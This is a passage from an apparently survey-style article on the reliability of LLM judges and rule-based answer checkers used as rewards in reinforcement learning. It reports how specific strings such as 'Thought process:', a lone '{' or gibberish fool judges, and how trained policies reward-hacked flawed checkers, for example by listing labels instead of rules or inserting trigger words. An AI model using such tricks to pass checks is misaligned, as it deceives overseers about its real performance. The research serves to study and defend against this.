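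The hypothesis that a judge checks its own answer instead of the response fits less well when the judge doesn't reason first. Llama 3 8B accepted 82.0% of the empty answers on AIME when it had to reply with a single word, but a model of that size could solve very few of those problems even with time to work on them. Acceptance also depended heavily on which empty answer was used. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of the AIME problems but a blank space on only 17.9% of the same problems, with the same reference answers. The two rates would have been about the same if it had ignored the response and checked only its own answer.

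A weaker version of the idea fits more of the results. The judge may answer yes because the problem and the correct answer in its prompt match each other, whether or not it has solved the problem. That would explain how a weak model can accept empty answers to so many hard problems, and why hiding the problem helps so much in mathematics. It doesn't explain why some strings fool the judge more often than others.

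Pairing empty answers with wrong reference answers would help to separate the two versions. A judge that solves the problem itself should then reject the empty answer, while one that relies on the reference should still accept it. Zhao and colleagues did not try this. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the judge's job as marking the candidate answer against the reference it was given, and under either version the judge has failed to do that.

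### Do the suggested precautions work?

Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized judges, caution with step-by-step reasoning and, for mathematics, leaving the problem out of the prompt.

The advice on size is based on one family of models. Llama 3 8B was almost as easy to fool as Llama 3 70B. Qwen2.5-7B did well with the original prompt, but its average false positive rate across all five datasets rose from 12.6% to 40.4% when the prompt was changed to ask for reasoning and the verdict was decided by vote.

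The evidence on reasoning and voting is mixed. Together they cut Qwen2.5-72B's overall average from 66.8% to 50.9%. They helped every judge except Qwen2.5-7B on the two general datasets, but made three of the four judges worse on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues introduced both at once, so their results don't show what either would do alone.

Leaving out the problem had the largest effect, but it can also make the judge less accurate, because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on what the problem asked. An answer of "3", for example, may be right if the problem asked for hours and wrong if it asked for minutes. They reported only how often the judge without the problem accepted empty answers, not how often it rejected correct ones. They also warn that answers to open-ended questions often can't be judged without the question.

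### One judge, two very different results

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that Qwen2.5-72B rarely accepted worthless answers. They submitted 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 mathematics problems, including stray symbols and random characters. The model accepted 0.4% of the symbols and 1.2% of the worthless answers overall. But in the study by Zhao and colleagues, the same model accepted punctuation marks and blank spaces on 70% to 87% of the MATH problems.

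The two teams worded the judge's task differently.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge see the problem? | Yes | No |
| What the prompt calls the work | A "solution process" | An "extracted answer" |
| When to reject, apart from a mismatch | If it is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous | If it is nonsensical, such as a random string |
| Form of the verdict | YES or NO and nothing else | 1 or 0, with room to reason first |

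The first difference explains most of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues removed the problem and kept the rest of their prompt essentially unchanged, Qwen2.5-72B's rates for the same four strings fell to between 0.9% and 6.8% on MATH, and to zero on GSM8K and AIME. That is close to the 0.4% that Huang and colleagues found, so the two studies do not really conflict. They gave the same model different tasks, and only Zhao and colleagues' original prompt included the problem.

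The instruction to reject nonsense may account for some of what remains, but neither team tested it separately. It is unlikely to be enough by itself, because the other prompt also told the judge to reject incomplete solutions, and Qwen2.5-72B ignored that instruction whenever it was shown the problem.

The prompt that omits the problem protects smaller judges much less. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave Huang and colleagues' version of this prompt to Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems and a lone "{" on 69%. Huang and colleagues had reported only 8.3% for the same model on symbols, but that was an average over several symbols, and they had not tested "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues note that the rate for a single string can differ from its group's average by up to 67 percentage points.

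Qwen2.5-7B also behaved very differently under the two prompts that hide the problem. With Zhao and colleagues' prompt, it accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of the MATH problems and on none from GSM8K or AIME. The room to reason may explain the difference, since the model's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6% when it reasoned before answering. This is a guess, because the studies used different problems as well as different wording.

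### Judges released in 2026

Most of these judges are now out of date. GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. Lyu and colleagues also tested two open models that Alibaba released in 2026 on the same 471 problems, using the prompt that leaves the problem out. They used 14 strings, one for each of the 13 kinds of worthless answer plus "Thought process:".

Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and the word "True" on 0.4%, and it never accepted any of the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% but "{" on 84.7%.

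The improvement is uneven. The opener that ruined the original training run hardly works on either model, while a single bracket still fools one of them most of the time. That bracket is not among the ten strings that Zhao and colleagues used, so a developer who checked Qwen3.6 with their list could easily have missed it. Lyu and colleagues tested both models with reasoning mode off and without showing them the problem, and they tested no closed models. Their results don't show how the strongest judges of 2026 would do, or how these two would do if they were shown the problem.

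### Training a judge to reject openers

Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair the judge. They started from a dataset by Su and colleagues (2025) with 160,000 examples, each containing a question, a reference answer, a response and a yes/no label. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each and kept only the first sentence, which was usually a statement that solving the problem requires finding a certain quantity. They labelled all of these sentences "no", added them to the original examples and trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined set.

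The repaired judges, called Master-RMs, almost never accepted the ten strings. The smaller one accepted them 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and the larger one 0.8% and 5.4%. Zhao and colleagues had kept the ten strings out of the new examples. Those examples contained only English opening sentences, yet the judges also learned to reject punctuation marks and foreign-language headings, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a list of phrases.

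The 20,000 truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. Su and colleagues had already trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original 160,000 examples to produce Multi-sub RM, the safest judge in the first table. It accepted empty answers at an average rate of 1.1%, against 12.6% for the model it was based on, so ordinary training examples and a different prompt had removed most of the problem before anyone added truncated answers. Those answers mainly helped where weaknesses remained. On NaturalReasoning, they lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's average rate from 5.2% to 0.7%.

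A judge that rejected nearly everything would also reject empty answers, so Zhao and colleagues checked how the repaired judges handled ordinary responses. Five of the researchers independently labelled 500 responses, 100 from each dataset, and took the majority label as correct. They measured each judge's agreement with these labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The smaller repaired judge scored 0.90, the same as GPT-4o, and Multi-sub RM scored 0.91, so the repair had not made the judge noticeably worse on ordinary responses.

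The same comparison with human labels shows why nobody had noticed the flaw earlier. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88, almost as high as the repaired judge, even though it accepted two-thirds of the empty answers. Ordinary responses nearly always contain some answer, so the comparison rarely tests how a judge treats responses without one.

Zhao and colleagues never used a repaired judge to train a policy. This is a serious gap because they chose the ten strings in advance, while a policy in training can try anything it can write. Gupta and Joshi point out the same limitation in their survey and describe a later study, *AdvJudge-Zero*, that did run the test. Li, Wu and Liu trained policies against a judge that gave yes/no verdicts, and half of their ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. They then searched for strings that fooled the judge and trained it to reject them, which greatly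 reduced the number of wrongly accepted answers during policy training and prevented the collapses.

When Li, Wu and Liu repeated the search on the repaired judges, they found new strings that those judges still accepted about 9% to 31% of the time. The policies in their runs had not found these strings, but Gupta and Joshi note that the evidence comes from a single pairing of policy and judge.

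## Checking mathematical answers with rules and then with a model

A rule check would reject a lone colon given as the area of a field, because a colon doesn't match the reference answer under any sensible rule. But rule checks also reject many correct answers whose notation they don't recognise. One remedy is to run the rule check first and then ask a judge model about the answers it rejects. This recovers many of the correct answers, but the judge could also accept the colon.

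### Correct answers that rules reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang and colleagues measured how often rule checks make each kind of error. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected 8,000 answers from several models. GPT-4o labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 (a kappa of 0.93).

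They then ran three rule-based checks on the answers of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. About 99% or more of the answers the checks accepted were correct, but recall, the share of correct answers that the checks accepted, was lower.

| Rule check | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
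| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The 86% average that the study highlights is for VERL's check alone, which mostly compares strings of characters. The other two checks can parse mathematical formulas and miss only about half as many correct answers.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the ways a correct answer can differ from the reference answer. The first two examples below come from Huang and colleagues and the rest from *TinyV*.

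| Reference answer | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| C(n, 4) | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 | Formula written out |
| π/4 | 45° | Radians or degrees |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Interval or inequality |
| 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 | Solutions combined or listed |
| Any odd number of participants | odd | Full phrase or one word |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | Exact or rounded |

A programmer could add a rule for each of these, but some of the rules would depend on the problem. The number π/4 is the same as 45° only if the problem asks for an angle. The last pair isn't strictly equal, and whether 85.71 should pass depends on how much precision the problem requires. A count of "correct answers rejected" therefore depends partly on how lenient the person counting is.

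Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of the 226,000 answers that a rule check called Prime Verifier had rejected were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rule's rejections, not of all correct answers. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 problems right and the rule accepts 93% of the correct answers. The rule rejects 63 correct answers and all 100 wrong ones, so 39% of its rejections are mistakes. This share grows as the model improves, even if the rule still accepts 93% of correct answers.

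Recall also seems to fall as models improve. Math-Verify averaged 92% on the two strongest models that Huang and colleagues tested and did better on the weaker ones. They attribute the difference to hard problems that only strong models can solve, which tend to have complicated answers. However, they compared different models rather than following one model through training. Rules do much worse outside mathematics. On a dataset of general science questions, the three checks had recall between 35% and 58%.

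In training, rejecting a correct answer can keep the model from learning anything from a problem, because GRPO provides no learning signal when the rule rejects every answer in a group. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, Prime Verifier accepted no answer to 50% of the problems, while their two labelling models accepted none for 35%.

### Full stops and settings

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested rule checks without needing anyone to label answers. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection had to be a mistake. The test used 4,990 reference answers and produced 307,420 verdicts from four rule-checking configurations, two of them different settings of Math-Verify.

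| Configuration | Accepted, of the rewrites it is meant to handle | Accepted, of all these rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Strings, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | about 42% |

The first column gives Xin's main result, which ranges from 53.8% to 95.2%. Each configuration's figure excludes the kinds of rewrite it is not claimed to support. For example, the string comparison rejected every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set, but these rejections did not count against it. The second column uses Xin's counts to add such cases back, and the string comparison no longer ranks first.

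Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the default Math-Verify setting's failures. Both Math-Verify settings accepted the LaTeX code for ½ but rejected the same code followed by a full stop. The configuration that ends with algebra crashed or otherwise failed to reach a verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted the rest.

These percentages don't estimate recall in training, because real answers don't contain each kind of rewrite equally often. Math-Verify's recall was 93% on the answers that Huang and colleagues collected. But the audit shows that naming a rule check doesn't fully specify it. The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so two laboratories could both report using it and get quite different scores.

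Xin also found a rule that accepts wrong answers. The configuration that compares numbers treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. For example, it accepts a count of 10,001 when the correct count is 10,000.

### Asking a judge about the rejections

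Huang and colleagues tested a combined design in which the rule checks every answer first. Answers that the rule accepts earn the reward, and only the ones it rejects go to the judge, which decides whether they earn it.

Let r be the share of good answers that the rule accepts. The remaining share, 1 − r, goes to the judge, which accepts a proportion m of them. The recall of the combination is therefore

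r + (1 − r)m.

The same reasoning applies to bad answers. If the rule accepts a share f of them and the judge accepts a proportion g of the rest, the false positive rate is

f + (1 − f)g.

The formula for recall reproduces the measured results. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify had a recall of 0.935, and the judge xVerify-3B accepted 65% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The formula gives 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.65 = 0.977, the recall that Huang and colleagues reported for the pair.

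The judge can only add acceptances, right or wrong, so neither rate can be lower than the rule's own. It can add few right ones, because the rule already accepts most good answers, but it can add many wrong ones, because the rule sends it nearly all the bad answers.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the rule accepts 279 of those and no wrong ones. The judge then receives the answers the rule rejected, 21 correct and 700 wrong. If it accepts two-thirds of the correct answers and only 2% of the wrong ones, it accepts 14 of each. Recall rises from 93% to 97.7%, but precision falls from 100% to 95.4%. Precision would fall much further if the judge accepted a larger share of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and a rule check accepted none.

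The value of g also depends on what the wrong answers look like. A lone bracket or a string of random characters always fails the rule and goes to the judge, so f is zero and the combination's false positive rate is g. If the judge accepts 60% of lone brackets, so does the combination, however well it does on ordinary answers.

### Requiring both to accept

The combined design accepts an answer if either the rule or the judge does. A stricter design would require both to accept it. In the table, m′ is the proportion of good answers accepted by the rule that the judge also accepts, and g′ is the same proportion for bad answers.

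| Design | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Gibberish accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | r | f | 0 |
| Either may accept | r + (1 − r)m | f + (1 − f)g | g |
| Both must accept | r × m′ | f × g′ | 0 |

Requiring both the rule and the judge to accept an answer blocks all gibberish, because the rule rejects it and the judge cannot overrule the rule. But it also rejects any correct answer that either of them rejects.

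Huang and colleagues did not test this design, but their results for DeepScaleR allow an estimate of its recall. Adding the rule's recall to the judge's double-counts the correct answers that both accept. Subtracting the recall of the either-may-accept design leaves the share of correct answers that both accept.

| Judge used with Math-Verify | Judge alone | Either may accept | Both must accept (estimate) |
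|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained DeepSeek judge | 77.4% | 96.8% | 74.1% |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek judge | 89.2% | 97.3% | 85.4% |
| xVerify-3B | 93.2% | 97.7% | 89.0% |

The first judge is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training in checking answers, and the second is a version that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned to check them. Requiring both Math-Verify and a model judge to accept an answer would give a lower recall than Math-Verify's 93.5% on its own, whichever of the three judges is used. Math-Verify accepts hardly any wrong answers, so the second check would reject more correct answers while catching very few wrong ones. Requiring both to accept makes more sense when the rule does accept wrong answers, as with 10,001 and 10,000.

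Requiring both the rule and the model to accept an answer might also work with a much looser rule that checks only whether the submission can be read as a mathematical expression. This rule would reject a lone bracket and still let most correct answers through to the judge, although answers in words would have to be handled separately. Gupta and Joshi report no test of this design in their survey.

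### What happened in training

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three datasets, using Math-Verify alone or in the either-may-accept design. For the two mathematics datasets, the table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks. For the science dataset, WebInstruct-Verified, it shows the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Checker used in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
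|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With the untrained DeepSeek judge | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| With General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding the untrained DeepSeek judge raised the score on DeepScaleR by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The largest gain, 3.6 points, came on the science dataset, where Math-Verify's recall was only 47% and a judge could therefore help the most.

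Xu and colleagues tested the same design with TinyV, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters that answers only True or False. They consulted it when Prime Verifier rejected an answer, which added 6% overhead to training. Average scores rose by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. However, they had chosen training problems on which the rule was known to reject correct answers, so TinyV had more correct answers to recover than usual. One of their four benchmarks contained only problems whose answers are hard for rules to check. Without that benchmark, the gains shrink to about 0.2 and 1.6 points. Gupta and Joshi also point out that *TinyV* does not report how often the judge accepts wrong answers, which is the main risk of the design.

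The fine-tuned DeepSeek judge shows how serious that risk can be. Huang and colleagues trained it on about 20,000 correct verdicts with the reasoning behind them. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. With these improvements, it should have given a better reward than the untrained judge.

Instead, the policy learned to fool it. To detect this, Huang and colleagues regularly had GPT-4o mark a sample of the policy's answers during training. For about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks. Then the reward jumped while GPT-4o's marks fell steeply, and the run eventually collapsed. The 55.6 in the table doesn't reflect the collapse because it comes from the best checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it. The same happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science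 dataset, where even the best checkpoint scored below the untrained policy.

Most of the outputs that fooled the judge were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. In one case the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy submitted "{". The judge filled in the 0.3 from the reference, treated the submission as the set {0.3}, and accepted it on the grounds that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number. In another case the judge copied out a string of gibberish and accepted it as equivalent to 2039191 without giving a reason.

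It is less clear why the policy didn't exploit the untrained DeepSeek judge as well. When Huang and colleagues tested both judges on worthless answers, the untrained judge accepted 23.6% of the symbols and 20.8% of the gibberish, while the fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% and 10.6%. Gibberish fooled the fine-tuned judge about half as often, yet it was one of the two tricks the policy used against that judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untrained judge, but both runs started from the same model, so weakness alone can't explain the difference.

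Average acceptance rates may be the wrong comparison. A trick becomes more common during training only if it gets a higher reward than the policy's other answers to the same problem. In a similar run, the average reward was above 0.5 by step 250, so a symbol that the judge accepted 30% of the time would usually get a lower reward than an ordinary answer. It would still get a higher reward on problems that the policy could not solve, and the judge may accept a particular symbol or string far more often than the average for its type.

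If the training runs used the same prompts as the fixed tests, part of the difference may also come from the prompts and not from fine-tuning. In the fixed tests, only the fine-tuned judge saw the problem, which can make a judge much easier to fool, and only the untrained judge was told to reject nonsense.

"Thought process:" easily fooled General-Verifier in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, yet General-Verifier improved on the rule alone with all three datasets. A policy may not exploit a weakness revealed by a test during one training run, but a longer run or a different policy might still exploit it.

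### Why did xVerify hold up?

One judge was hard to fool both in the fixed tests and in training. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a family of judges to give a verdict of correct or incorrect without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues tested two of these judges with their worthless answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% on average and the 3-billion-parameter version accepted 0.4%, compared with 18.8% for the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge.

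They then trained a policy on DeepScaleR with the larger version as the judge. At the steps they reported, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks. The policy's score on the AIME 2024 competition reached 21.7 at step 550, slightly above the best earlier run's 20.4. However, the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge had failed at about step 450, so this test ran only about 100 steps past that point.

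Huang and colleagues call xVerify "discriminative", meaning that it classifies an answer directly, and call judges that write out their reasoning "generative". They offer two reasons why discriminative judges are more robust. First, a misleading answer can steer the reasoning that a generative judge writes, as when "{" became {0.3}. Second, training only on correct/incorrect verdicts may teach a model to ignore superficial features of the answer.

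The first reason is not enough on its own, because judges that skip the reasoning can be very easy to fool. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B gave one-word verdicts and still accepted most of the empty answers. Policies also learned to exploit the yes/no judge in *AdvJudge-Zero*.

Reasoning does not always make a judge easy to fool, either. Huang and colleagues gave the same Qwen2.5-72B room to reason, and it was rarely fooled, though their prompt did not include the problem. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as a judge that saw the problem and was told to reject placeholders and incomplete answers. It accepted 3 of 60 empty answers and made no other mistakes on the constructed test cases, which included changes of notation and numbers that were off by one. This 5% rate comes from a small test of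 a single trick, but it is far below the rates of 80% or more that some older judges reached.

The second reason fits the evidence better, but it is hard to separate from the effect of the training data. Chen and colleagues made xVerify by fine-tuning ordinary chat models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on 43,204 labelled responses. The responses came from 15 models, some of them weak, and covered multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions as well as mathematics. Under the labelling rules, a response was incorrect if it gave no clear final answer, or if it was irrelevant to the question but happened to contain the correct answer.

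The fine-tuned DeepSeek judge was trained on much narrower data. Its examples came from 1,000 mathematics problems, and a single strong model wrote all the responses, so the judge probably saw few without an answer. Its weakness could therefore come from reasoning before its verdict, from its training data, or from both. To separate these causes, one model could be fine-tuned twice on the same responses, once to give its verdict directly and once to reason first. Neither team did this, so the results support using xVerify but not the general claim that discriminative judges are safer.

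A more accurate and robust judge may also improve training only slightly. On the mathematics questions in xVerify's own test set, the 7-billion-parameter version of xVerify was right 96.4% of the time and Math-Verify 86.7%. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that training with xVerify as the source of reward improved on training with Math-Verify by only 0.8 points.

### A rule that checks the wrong property

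The rules so far have mostly failed by rejecting good work. A rule can also accept bad work, even when it is applied correctly, if it checks the wrong property. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied logic puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to find the rule behind the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if it gets every label right.

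Some models passed this check by listing the labels (train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound, and so on) instead of finding a rule. GPT-5 also produced such a list in a form that looked like a rule, under which a train is eastbound if it contains one of several individually named cars.

Helff and colleagues detected these answers by renaming the trains and cars without changing anything else. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train 0 doesn't. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles and ran both checks on every answer. The table shows the results for the 250 hardest puzzles.

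| Model | Passed both checks | Passed only before renaming | Score if only labels count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 puzzle | about 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 puzzles | about 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | none | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 puzzles | about 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | none | 1% |

With the original check alone, GPT-5 nano would have beaten GPT-5 by a wide margin, although GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3% of the puzzles. More reasoning led GPT-5 mini both to use the shortcut more often and to solve more puzzles properly.

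Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcut to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, because they found it only in models trained that way. This is weak evidence, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models and because two of the three OLMo models trained that way never used the shortcut.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the puzzles, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renamed version. When the original check was the reward, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the renamed version levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. When the renamed version was the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

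This repair needs no judge, because an ordinary program can rename trains. But it blocks only answers that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its features, such as "a red car followed by a short blue one", and join the descriptions with "or". This list would still pass after the trains are renamed, because their colours and lengths stay the same. To catch it, the checker would have to test the rule on trains the model hadn't been given.

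## Training against a checker with a known flaw

Policies exploited some of the judges described so far but not others, even when fixed tests had found weaknesses in both groups. It is hard to tell why from those runs, because nobody has a full list of what a language model will accept, and researchers had to use another model to estimate a policy's true accuracy during training.

Several teams have planted flaws in otherwise correct checkers, on tasks where a program can compute the right answer. They know which bad answers the checker accepts, and they can compare the reward with the true score at every training step.

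### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct, and are otherwise random. Let *r* be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let ρ₊ be the false positive rate and ρ₋ the false negative rate. A wrong answer then earns ρ₊ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ₋, which a single formula can express:

expected reward = ρ₊ + J × r, where J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

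A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones has J = 0.85. A policy that is right 30% of the time earns an average reward of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.305. If it improves to 60%, it earns 0.56, so a true gain of 0.30 raises the reward by 0.255.

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, which removes the constant ρ₊ and leaves a signal with the correct direction and 85% of its full strength. Dividing by the spread of the rewards changes the strength again but not the direction. An analysis by Rad and colleagues, summarized by Gupta and Joshi, predicts that the policy learns at a rate scaled by J when J is positive, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative, because the checker then rewards wrong answers more than correct ones on average.

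Experiments with deliberately flipped rewards partly support this. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, it did not learn. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was 0.4. Random errors also slow learning, so they can lower the final score if training stops before the policy has caught up.

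J explains even less about a well-known result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Another is that training strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in code.

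Nearly everything known about flawed checkers comes from a narrow set of experiments. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several central results come from a single run.

### Errors tied to a feature

The formula assumes a fixed ρ₊. But if a checker accepts every output that contains a certain word, ρ₊ depends on how often the policy's wrong answers contain that word. Suppose 5% of them do at first and the checker makes no other mistakes, so J = 0.95. If the policy learns to use the word every time, ρ₊ rises to 1 and J falls to 0. The checker then accepts every answer, so its verdicts give the policy no further information about correctness.

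For example, in a group of eight outputs, two are correct and one is wrong but contains the word. The checker gives these three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0, so the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. The advantage of each accepted output, meaning its reward relative to the group, is (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ 1.29.

| Outputs | Advantage with a correct checker | Advantage with the flawed checker |
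|---|---|---|
| Two correct | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| One wrong, with the word | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five wrong, without it | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The update makes the wrong output more probable by the same rule it applies to the two correct ones. If the checker's mistakes were random, they would probably favour different kinds of wrong answer and their effects would largely cancel out over many groups, but when the word causes the mistakes, each of these updates makes the word more probable.

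Gupta and Joshi also describe errors that depend on the question instead of the output. When researchers replaced reference answers with a model's own typical mistakes, the policy could not trigger the error at will, but it still learned from the wrong answers. The drop in performance grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% of the references replaced to 9.8 points with all of them replaced. A method that corrects for random errors did not help, even with the true error rates.

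### Rewarding "Certainly" and "python"

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of random errors and errors tied to a feature. The team trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO for 500 steps. A program checked each answer against the correct one, and the team added one flaw at a time to its verdicts. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo3-7B 16.2%.

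| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
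| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed training, because they weaken the signal without favouring any one kind of wrong answer. Rejecting one answer format also only delayed training, because the policy could learn to avoid that format. In an extreme version of this flaw, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned arithmetic.

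The two trigger words did much more damage, and their effects differed because of what the models wrote along with each word. The policy trained with "Certainly" began its answers with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Every output now passed, so accuracy stopped improving. The policy trained with "python" wrote Python code followed by an arbitrary number as the code's supposed output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.054. Because each reward for the word also rewarded this way of answering, the policy lost the arithmetic ability it had started with.

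Whether a trigger spreads depends on the checker's reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked the spread of traits in small models with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In that equation, a trait becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with reward. For a trigger that each output either contains or doesn't, the covariance is

p × (r_t − r̄),

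where *p* is the share of outputs with the trigger, r_t is their average reward and r̄ is the average reward of all outputs. A trigger that never appears has p = 0 and can't spread. This fits a further test by Egashira and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw did no harm.

Whether a trigger does damage depends on the true reward. Egashira and colleagues measure this by its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get from a correct checker. It is positive if those outputs tend to be better than the others and negative if they tend to be worse. The team trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four phrases are typical:

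| Trigger | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The first two phrases are part of ordinary working, so the policy kept adding numbers but stopped improving. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating those instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, but it was less than half as common at the start. The policy stopped using it and did about as well as with a correct checker.

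Egashira and colleagues say that phrases like "let me verify" disappear because the true reward doesn't reinforce them. This can't be the full explanation, because the policy never received the true reward, and the flawed checker rewarded every output with the phrase. Perhaps the more common ways of reaching a correct answer spread first. Once those earned almost full reward, r_t − r̄ would have been close to zero, and using the phrase would have added little reward.

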